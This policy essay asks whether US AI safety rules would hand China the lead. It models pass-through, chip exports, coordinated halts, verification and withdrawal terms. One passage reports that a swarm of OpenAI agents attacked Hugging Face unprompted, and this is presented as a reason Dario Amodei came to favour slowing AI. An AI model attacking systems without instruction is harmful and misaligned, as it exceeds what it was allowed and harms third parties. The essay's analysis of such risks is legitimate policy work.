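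General complaints about regulation obscure the difference between safety requirements and other rules. In Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), a conversation about AI and the American economy, Andreessen argues that the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, and names regulation, policy choices and infrastructure. He may well be right, but delays in permitting power plants are not evidence against requiring safety tests.

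The claim that China would lose less time than the US is mostly correct for rules that bind only Americans. The pass-through, meaning the share of an American delay that also slows China, is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, so any American delay shortens the US lead by at least half the length of the delay.

Some opponents of regulation make claims that would weaken this premise. Andreessen Horowitz's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), the summary of an interview with the firm's co-founder, claims that American labs employ so many Chinese nationals that "keeping secrets was always a delusion". An employee's nationality is poor evidence of leaking. But if secrets did leak that easily, the pass-through would be high.

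Arbel and Tokson describe another way for knowledge to spread. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach could succeed. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. During an American pause, Chinese developers would get fewer such hints. The effect is hard to measure, since DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea. The effect also applies more to breakthroughs than to routine improvements.

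### Whether a few months could decide anything

With a pass-through of 0.3, American developers would have to stop completely for 8.6 to 12.9 months to lose the lead that Sacks describes. If Trump's estimate of a year is right, they would have to stop for 17 months. A larger lead weakens the case against a short delay, so Trump's confidence in the American position undercuts his warning about losing it.

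A delay could still matter if it left China ahead, or close enough to take advantage, at a crucial moment. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that most technologies have no such moment. Nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in a way that permanently changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. Being two years behind in AI would normally mean having slightly worse AI. The main exception Scott Alexander allows is a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a country six months ahead gains an overwhelming advantage overnight.

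That exception is a problem for people who dismiss the dangers of AI but insist on winning the race. A few months matter little if AI is an ordinary technology, but a great deal if it could suddenly become superhuman. In that case, making sure that people can control it also matters a great deal.

A reasonable position lies between the two. A weapon can decide a conflict without any takeoff, and Alexander concedes that the United States' brief nuclear monopoly was enough to win a war. Bauschard gives a modern example in which China can attack American weapons and infrastructure through computer networks, and the United States can't detect the attacks or recover from them. A gap of several months in hacking ability could be serious if one side used it before the other could repair its software. Anyone making the argument on these grounds should say which ability they mean, how long the advantage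 would last and whether defenses could keep up, because a general ranking of models doesn't show any of these.

Arbel and Tokson think self-improving AI is the strongest argument for a lasting lead, but they doubt the argument. They expect diminishing returns, and think shortages of hardware and electricity would eventually slow progress and give the follower time to catch up. An electricity shortage would favor China. Chinese electricity demand grew by about 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with around 130 in the United States, according to Klaassen and McDonald's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026). But if shortages slowed progress only after two rapid years, the follower could already have lost a conflict in the first year. METR's November assessment of faster research at Anthropic, published six months after Arbel and Tokson's article, also makes rapid progress harder to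 dismiss.

China's plans offer some reassurance. Its AI+ Initiative, a national strategy for spreading AI through industry, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, and in its latest five-year plan the government promises only to "explore development paths" for it. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted move to centralize compute, which a serious state project would need. But plans can change quickly, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier without a state project.

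### Weighing lost months against prevented harm

The last premise compares two risks, and a simple calculation shows what it takes for the comparison to favor a rule. Assume the kind of race that is worst for regulation, in which whoever leads at one decisive moment gains lasting power. Assume also that, without the rule, the American lead at that moment is equally likely to be any length from zero to 12 months. Each month that a rule takes off the lead then raises the chance of a Chinese win by one twelfth, or about 8 percentage points. The rule is worthwhile if:

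fall in the chance of catastrophe > rise in the chance of a Chinese win × (harm of a Chinese win / harm of catastrophe)

With a pass-through of 0.3, disclosure laws that add 2% to training costs shorten the lead by two to four days. A 60-to-90-day wait, which delays American developers by 3.5 to 5 months, shortens it by about 2.5 to 3.5 months. The table gives the smallest fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, that would justify each rule.

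| How bad a Chinese win would be | Disclosure laws | 60-to-90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| as bad as the catastrophe | 0.6 to 1.2 | 20 to 29 |
| a tenth as bad | 0.06 to 0.12 | 2 to 3 |

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. If the risk is 10%, the long wait could never be worthwhile for someone who considers a Chinese win as bad as human extinction, because it would have to remove more risk than there is. For someone who considers a Chinese win a tenth as bad, the wait would have to remove a fifth to nearly a third of the risk, which would be difficult but possible.

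Disclosure laws need to achieve far less, but they would still have to remove up to an eighth of a 10% risk to satisfy someone who weighs the two outcomes equally. Laws that set no minimum standard for testing might not do that. The requirement is easier to meet because companies already do much of the work, which puts the laws' true burden below 2%, and because a few days' delay would make almost no difference in a more gradual contest.

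The real disagreement among many of the participants is about the ratio of harms. Trump says the disasters people warn about "won't happen", and on that view no safety rule can justify any delay. Amodei has two worries, both of which make a Chinese win worse: that Chinese projects would take risks with alignment that American companies avoid, and that China could dominate democracies militarily if it avoided those risks too.

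A large American lead also carries risks. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. If that fear is justified, some of the months of lead lost to a safety rule were less valuable than they seemed.

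Few politicians apply the argument about China to every AI rule. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones, but is also working on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. The next Congress will probably have to settle for a bill of similar scope. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute analyst points out that any AI law would have to survive a veto by a president who favors light regulation.

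### Chip exports would matter far more

Alexander's main reply is that chip sales affect the balance much more than safety rules do. His Astral Codex Ten post reports projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the United States allowed sales of an advanced Nvidia chip that the two governments were then discussing, the advantage would fall to about two to one. In one scenario with aggressive exports, China would add more computing power than the United States.

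Alexander's rule of thumb, that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, converts these ratios into time.

| Change | American advantage in compute | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to training costs | from 10 times to 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Smuggling at its usual rate | from 31 times to 10 | 6 to 12 months |
| Sales of the advanced chip | from 10 times to 2 | 8 to 17 months |

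The chip sales would shorten the lead by about 80 times as much as the safety rules would. The rule of thumb probably overstates the effect of compute, since Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity but leads by only six to nine months. If the rule is scaled to those estimates, the chip sales would shorten the lead by five to seven months, which is still most of it, and the effect of the safety rules would shrink in the same proportion. The Institute's ratios also describe chips added in a single year, so the full loss would take time to build up.

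American policy has since moved partway toward allowing more exports. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Klaassen and McDonald wrote the following month that the administration had eased some controls while keeping restrictions on the most advanced technology. Wang's estimate of a sevenfold advantage dates from November 2026, so the advantage had not fallen to two to one by then. But the estimate measures existing capacity, which responds slowly to new sales.

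Sacks has opposed strict safety rules and also worked to loosen chip controls. Alexander finds it hard to take this combination seriously as a plan for beating China. Sacks has a coherent defense. For him, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and he would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to make its own. Alexander answers that China will develop its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. But if winning means selling the most chips and software, a few days' delay to a new model hardly matters, which further weakens the case against disclosure laws.

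The comparison suggests which policy should take priority. Stopping chip smuggling would gain the US many times more than repealing SB 53, and the agency that polices smuggling has about $50 million a year, by Alexander's account. The comparison doesn't prove that safety rules are harmless, and a member of Congress could consistently favor both restricting chips and avoiding burdens on US developers.

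### Rules that could protect the lead

Some safety rules might lengthen the lead by making American technology harder to steal. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and Alexander calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity law. Chip tracking, which safety advocates want partly to monitor a future international pause in AI development, would also expose chip smuggling.

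A small improvement in security would offset the time that disclosure laws take off a lead. If a theft would erase a six-month lead, laws that shorten the lead by two to four days need to lower the chance of such a theft by only 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points to make up for the loss.

It is uncertain whether disclosure rules improve security, because a company can describe weak security accurately and still comply. Anthropic and OpenAI also have strong commercial reasons to protect their models without a law. Arbel and Tokson respond that racing makes security worse because companies in a hurry neglect it. A minimum security standard would probably do more to protect the US lead than a disclosure requirement, but it would also cost more.

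Alexander suggests two other ways mild rules could help. They might prevent a small disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack that makes a handful of people sick, that could frighten a government into imposing much harsher rules. They might also strengthen the people in China who want their own government to take safety seriously. Neither effect is quantified. The first seems more likely, since governments have often overreacted after a catastrophe.

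### Trust, adoption and what Americans would accept

Klaassen and McDonald think the country that uses AI most widely will gain more than the one with slightly better models, and that people won't use AI they distrust. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. They recommend independent evaluation and transparent governance to close the gap.

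The survey doesn't show that such measures would work. Klaassen and McDonald themselves attribute Chinese trust largely to decades in which new technology visibly improved daily life, and China's rapid adoption came with weaker protections for privacy and civil liberties. Safety tests also wouldn't address some causes of American distrust, such as fear of losing a job.

Distrust can still affect the lead directly by limiting where companies build data centers. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their community, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). If local opposition left developers with 5% less compute, they would fall about two weeks behind, at least twice the estimated delay from the disclosure laws. Safety rules would reduce this opposition only if opponents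 are concerned about dangerous AI as well as noise and electricity bills.

In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious reason to favor delay, since former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded it to strengthen the United States in its competition with China. But the question combined AI safety with data security, which is popular on its own, and didn't say how much slower progress would be. Some of the 80% might change their minds if the alternative were a Chinese lead. A better poll would offer specific trades, such as a three-month delay that halves the American lead.

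### Chinese reactions

Chinese commentators did not treat Amodei's plan as helpful to China. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology analyst Xiang Ligang called Amodei's remarks about China "hostile" and "groundless". Xiang found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to restrict its access to chips and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models.

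Their anger makes sense, because Amodei's plan combines a slowdown with tighter limits on chips and a crackdown on distillation. He predicts that these restrictions would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Leavy mainly criticizes the parts of the plan that would slow the United States, while the Chinese critics focus on those that would slow China. Global Times is state-run, so its article shows the position that Beijing wants to present in public. Chinese officials could privately welcome an American slowdown while objecting to the restrictions that come with it.

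American talk of winning also affects the debate inside China. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Transformer attributes this account to Samm Sacks, a researcher who attended. People on each side can then point to the other's haste as a reason not to slow down, so American politicians may make China less willing to accept limits by repeatedly claiming that it never would.

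### Which rules the argument defeats

The argument works against some kinds of rule but not others. The estimates below start from a six-month lead and use a pass-through of 0.3. The estimate for the year-long halt uses a range of 0.1 to 0.3 instead, because the pass-through falls during a long pause.

| Rule that binds only Americans | Delay to American developers | Lead afterward | Does the argument succeed? |
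|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing laws | 3 to 6 days | 5.9 months | No, unless compliance slows research far more than Alexander expects |
| 14-day wait before new models assist research | about 4 weeks | 5.4 months | Only in a very close and decisive race |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 2.5 to 3.6 months | Often, unless the wait prevents a great deal of harm |
| Halt to all capability research for a year | 12 months | China ahead by 2.4 to 4.8 months | Yes, for anyone who considers a Chinese lead a serious danger |
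| Heavy duties on organizations that use AI | little or none | about 6 months | Yes for adoption, no for the lead |

The argument succeeds most clearly against the year-long halt. A person who thinks catastrophe is very likely could still support the halt, but would have to accept that China would probably take the lead. Few prominent supporters of a pause ask for one on those terms. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty to pause AI, as Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) reports. If China obeyed such a treaty, the premise that it would slow down less would no longer hold, so the dispute would be about whether China would obey.

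The argument that regulation helps China does apply to rules that place heavy burdens on AI users, because those rules slow adoption, where China is already strong. China deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and 260 Chinese hospitals use DeepSeek's models, according to Klaassen and McDonald. But most of those burdens come from discrimination and consumer protection laws, so they are a poor reason to oppose safety rules for a handful of developers.

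Leavy's point about open-weight models is also about adoption. By Leavy's figures, users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. A rule that stopped American companies from releasing open weights would leave even more of that market to China, but it wouldn't delay the leading American developers.

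## Designing a safety commitment that leaves the balance unchanged

A safety requirement that binds only American developers shortens the American lead unless something else makes up for it. If American developers halt all capability research for two months, and half of that delay also slows China (a pass-through of 0.5), a six-month lead falls to five months. A pass-through of 0.5 is the top of the plausible range, so such a halt would shorten the lead by at least about one month. The United States can accept the loss, offset it, or ask China to accept a requirement of its own.

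### Spending part of the lead

The simplest option is to accept a smaller lead. Amodei suggested this in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months making sure its AI was safe. He did not think this would be possible in an even race, because both countries would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going.

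Six months is a quarter of a two-year lead, but a quarter of a six-month lead is only six weeks. Giving up six weeks would allow a three-month halt if the pass-through is 0.5, but a halt of just over two months if it is 0.3.

The US could use part of its lead to halt development for safety without an agreement with China or inspectors there. Congress could bind every American company with one law, whereas no authority can bind both countries, whose relations Amodei described as a kind of anarchy. But halting alone changes the balance, and the lead soon runs out. Three two-month halts would use up half of the lead in the example. Developers may also become less careful as their lead shrinks.

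Parrack would rather have a safety commitment use up compute than delay development by months. By Parrack's estimate, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China put half of its compute into research, American developers could put twice as much as China into research and still have 16 times as much left over for customers and safety work. Under the square-root rule used earlier, American research would be about 1.4 times as fast as China's.

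One difficulty is that America's chips are split among competing companies, while China might pool its own in a single project. If three American labs each kept twice that project's research compute, together they would need a third of the American total, instead of the ninth that one lab would need. That still looks feasible, but the calculation assumes export controls hold and leaves out copying, which lets a follower make progress without much compute.

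### Offsetting the cost

The United States could slow China by as much as a safety commitment slows its own progress. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its adversary, and that accelerating leaves less time to be careful. He therefore favored export controls, which widen the gap and give the leader extra time to use for safety.

In the example, the offset has to be worth one month. If Chinese compute grows 2.5-fold a year, controls could achieve this by leaving China with about 7% less compute than it would otherwise have.

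Only additional controls can offset the lead lost to a safety rule. Today's lead already reflects the controls in force, which Anthropic credits with part of the democracies' advantage in compute, so keeping them offsets nothing. Neither does adding a control that Washington would have imposed anyway. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in mid-November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. If the department would have done this without any safety rule, the new limits may lengthen the lead, but a two-month halt would still shorten it by a month.

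Timing is another weakness. A halt takes a month off the US lead immediately, while chip limits work slowly, as Chinese developers fail to get chips they would have bought. The lead would shrink first and recover later, which would do little to reassure someone who expects a decisive moment soon.

Developers can also offset a delay by using the time to protect their models from theft. Suppose there is a 50% chance that China steals enough to erase the whole lead. Without the halt, the expected lead is half of six months, or three months. If the halt lowers the chance of theft to 40%, the expected lead is 60% of five months, which is also three. Parrack doubts that the labs are on course to withstand a government's hackers and thinks they would probably need help, so two months of extra work might not lower the risk that much. Still, developers can improve security without China's consent,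 and the improvement is worth having even if the halt is never repeated.

### Making each side's duty depend on the other's

A third option is for each country to slow down only as long as the other does. This limits what an honest country can lose. If the two governments divided the two-month halt into four stages of two weeks, and China ignored the first stage, the United States could refuse to begin the second. It would have lost about a week of its lead instead of a month. But each government would have to learn within two weeks what the other had done, and stopping and restarting research is disruptive.

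Conditions can also prevent a commitment from ever starting, because each side has a reason to wait for the other. And if an American safety rule ends whenever China cheats, Chinese officials can in effect repeal it, even though American AI systems would be as dangerous as before. Someone who worries mainly about those systems should want part of the duty to be unconditional. For example, American developers might halt for two weeks whatever China does, and for another six weeks only if China joins in.

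In 2025, Amodei was fairly skeptical of agreements with China. He guessed that treaties or shared goals might make things 10% safer, and thought governments should "absolutely seize that 10%". He expected them to go further only if they had compelling evidence that AI threatened the United States, China and every other country.

### Sharing safety methods and accepting different duties

In the lead formula, every change in the lead is proportional to the length of the delay. If a better method let American developers meet the same safety standard in one month instead of two, a one-sided requirement would shorten their lead by two weeks instead of a month. A faster method also reduces the shift when the rule favors the United States, so it brings almost any commitment closer to neutral.

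Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods for making AI systems more reliable. The risk is that some of these methods also improve capability, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Tests are safer to share than training methods because they can reveal that a model is dangerous without showing anyone how to build a more capable one.

The two countries could also accept different duties that have the same effect. Suppose China begins its own two-month halt only after waiting for the delayed American work. Its developers lose three months in all, and the American lead grows from six months to seven, which a Chinese negotiator could reasonably object to. The lead would stay at six months if China halted for only one month, or if it instead required its developers to spend about 8% more compute on safety testing.

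Such terms are hard to defend in public. American opponents would notice that their companies had to wait twice as long, and the justification would rest on a pass-through that nobody has measured well. Terms worded equally for both sides are easier to explain, even where they are less neutral.

### Amodei's three steps and the AI Futures Project's alternative

According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei still thought in January 2026 that slowing AI down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. He had changed his mind by September because, as he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to.

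The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
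3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps don't have to happen in this order. Anthropic committed to the first immediately and has since begun working with evaluators. In his November essay, Amodei added that the United States should pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

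Starting with evaluators makes sense even for someone who cares mostly about the third step. An agreement with China would need people who can tell whether a lab has really slowed down, and American companies are a good place for them to learn how.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. With a pass-through of 0.3, a one-year delay in the United States alone would shorten its lead by 8.4 months, and a two-year delay would shorten it by nearly 17, so a six-month lead would not be enough for either. The plan therefore works only if tighter controls first widen the lead considerably, as he predicts they would, or if China slows down too.

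The Toda Peace Institute agrees with Amodei about the scale of the challenge but argues that governance must extend beyond a single coalition of democracies. It wants a United Nations process for verifying the most advanced AI, which would draw on decades of arms control and use methods that work even when countries distrust each other. It also wants an international body with the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. This would go far beyond anything Washington or Beijing has accepted.

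The AI Futures Project reverses Amodei's priorities. Lifland expects safety to require many years of slowdown, so the project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

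Pausing before the talks makes the offer more credible but weakens the fallback. With a six-month lead and a pass-through of 0.3, four months of talks would leave the United States with a lead of 3.2 months, and China would catch up after 8.6 months. Arms control talks often take longer than that. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons four years before the test ban opened for signature, but it could wait because it had far more test data than China. It has no comparable margin in AI, so a pause would need a deadline. A three-month deadline, for example, would leave a lead of 3.9 months.

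Much of the disagreement is over how much time safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, a wider lead could in principle provide that time. If the research takes many years, no plausible lead is long enough, and an agreement is the only way to slow down without falling behind.

### Whether export controls and cooperation conflict

Chinese critics see a contradiction in asking for China's help with safety while restricting its access to chips and models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that the proposals combine safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests in one framework.

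The objection has some force because Amodei wants the restrictions to widen the American lead. His plan as a whole isn't balance-neutral, and he doesn't claim it is. A Chinese official deciding whether to accept a slowdown would naturally count the chip limits against the deal. The crackdown on distillation is a further problem because China's commerce ministry calls the American accusations groundless, and a government is unlikely to sign a promise to stop something it denies is happening.

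Rivals can agree on some limits while competing over everything else. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a promise to keep people involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne. He is probably right, because that promise delays nobody's models. A halt to research, by contrast, directly affects who is ahead.

Washington could also offer to loosen the controls as part of a deal. Amodei noted in 2025 that an American company can cut off rented chips instantly, while a developer that owns its chips can keep training new models. Renting out compute would therefore be a safer concession than selling chips. In the case where a two-month halt in both countries lengthens the American lead to seven months, the United States could let Chinese developers rent about 8% more compute than they would otherwise have. It could end the arrangement if they cheated,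 though they would keep any models they had already trained.

American policy has been moving the other way, since the November restrictions cover rented chips. Beijing might not have much interest in permission to buy more of the chips already on sale, either. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under license, because China is trying to build its own chips.

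### What the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

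Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

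Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne reports that they agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) reported that Trump said afterward they had agreed to work out joint safety measures. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

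These steps leave the balance unchanged because they don't delay anyone. They could still help with a more demanding agreement, since the incident channel could carry notices that a developer had stopped or restarted its research. The governments would first have to settle who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained these points.

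### A two-month halt, worked through

This version of the opening example keeps the two-month halt, the six-month lead and the pass-through of 0.5, but China may join the halt.

- **Only the United States halts.** American developers lose two months and Chinese developers lose one, because they have less American work to learn from. The lead is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 months.
- **Both halt, and China's delays add up.** Chinese developers lose one month waiting for American work and two more to their own halt. The lead is 6 − 2 + 3 = 7 months.
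- **Both halt, and China's delays overlap.** Chinese developers lose only the larger of the two delays, which is two months. The lead is 6 − 2 + 2 = 6 months.
- **China serves half of its halt, and its delays add up.** Chinese developers lose one month to waiting and one to the halt. The lead is 6 − 2 + 2 = 6 months.
- **China serves half of its halt, and its delays overlap.** Chinese developers lose one month in all. The lead is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 months, as if China had never joined.

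Whether the delays overlap depends largely on the dates of the halt. If both countries stop and restart on the same days and comply in between, all later work in each country happens two months later than it would have, and the lead stays at six months. If China halts after it has already had to wait for American work, the halt adds to that delay.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of the pass-through, still with a six-month lead.

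| Who halts for two months | Lead if pass-through is 0.1 | Lead if it is 0.3 | Lead if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | 4.2 months | 4.6 months | 5 months |
| Both, delays add up | 6.2 months | 6.6 months | 7 months |
| Both, delays overlap | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| China serves half, delays add up | 5.2 months | 5.6 months | 6 months |
| China serves half, delays overlap | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |

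A fully kept halt on common dates is the only arrangement in the table that leaves the lead unchanged whatever the pass-through is. This is a strong argument for common dates, given how uncertain the pass-through is. But such a halt leaves no room for cheating, because any part that China skips reduces the American lead by the same amount, until the loss is as large as if China had never joined. When the delays instead add up, China can skip a share of the halt equal to the pass-through before the lead starts to shrink. It has to observe 90% of its halt if the pass-through is 0.1, 70% if it is 0.3, and 50% if it is 0.5.

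A broken promise matters more when the lead is small, though the size of the lead doesn't change any of these shares. With a pass-through of 0.3, a halt that only the United States observes shortens its lead by 1.4 months, which is 12% of a twelve-month lead, 23% of a six-month lead and 47% of a three-month lead.

### What verification has to detect

Inspectors can't know in advance whether China's delays will add up or overlap, so a cautious American government would plan for overlap. If it is willing to lose two weeks of its lead, inspectors have to be able to detect Chinese developers secretly working for more than two weeks of a two-month halt. They also have to detect it quickly, since a report made after the halt ends can only affect the next one.

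Inspectors need direct evidence of what developers are doing, such as records of chip use and the dates when work stopped and restarted. Comparing the two countries' models won't be enough, because the halt could change the lead by one or two months at most, while published estimates of the lead differ by far more than that and change between model releases.

Large training runs are much easier to detect than experiments. A large run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while an experiment can be small, and a company could hide it among the computing it does for customers. But the estimates for Anthropic's delay suggest that halting large training runs slows progress only a little if experiments continue, so the work that matters most for the lead is also the hardest to monitor.

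Embedded evaluators might solve part of this problem, because people inside a company can see what its researchers work on. China would have to accept evaluators that the United States trusts, and American companies would worry about revealing their methods to Chinese evaluators. Both sides could let the evaluators see only schedules, staffing and records of chip use. That would protect secrets, but the evaluators would be more likely to miss a small hidden project.

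### Signs that a commitment has stopped being neutral

A commitment that leaves the balance unchanged at first can shift it later if a developer cheats or the assumptions behind the commitment no longer hold. The agreement should list the signs of both problems in advance and specify a response to each sign.

| Sign | What may have happened | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that should be idle stay busy during a halt | a developer is serving less than it promised | demand an explanation within days, then suspend the next stage |
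| Chinese models still improve at full speed late in a long halt | the pass-through is lower than assumed, or research is continuing in secret | inspect, then recalculate each side's duty |
| A leading developer turns out to be exempt | the threshold for revenue or compute is in the wrong place | extend the rule before the next halt |
| Someone steals a leading model | the lead is much smaller than it was | hold an emergency review |
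| Either government changes its chip controls | the countries' compute is growing at different rates than before | recalculate any duty based on compute |
| One side passes the required safety tests much faster | the same standard now costs the two sides different amounts | share the method, or revise the standard |

Some of these signs can appear without cheating. As explained earlier, Chinese models could seem to catch up early in an American pause even if their developers depended on copying. If either side could leave whenever a benchmark moved, a few noisy scores might end an agreement that both countries were keeping. It would be safer to let a change in scores trigger an inspection, and to allow withdrawal only if inspectors find a violation or the other side refuses to admit them.

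Responses should be proportionate to the violation. Suppose Chinese developers skip two weeks of a halt that both sides agreed to observe on the same dates, which shortens the American lead by two weeks. With a pass-through of 0.5, American developers could recover the loss by cutting a month from their next required delay, since half of any time they gain also helps China. This correction preserves the agreement but removes a month of the safety work that the delay was for.

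For serious violations, the speed of the exit matters most. While American developers are stopped and Chinese developers are secretly working at full effort, the loss is:

months of lead lost = (1 − *s*) × months from the start of the cheating to the American restart

With *s* at 0.3, the United States would lose about one month of its lead if inspectors needed a month to discover the violation and officials took two more weeks to respond. The nuclear test ban requires six months' notice before a country can withdraw. The same notice period in an AI agreement would take away another 4.2 months, most of the current lead.

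With a very short notice period, each side would keep its researchers ready to restart and worry that the other was about to leave. A fixed end date avoids some of this. If a halt expires after two months unless both governments renew it, either can let it lapse without accusing the other of anything. If both have complied but the safety work isn't finished, they can extend the halt on the same dates for both sides without changing the lead.
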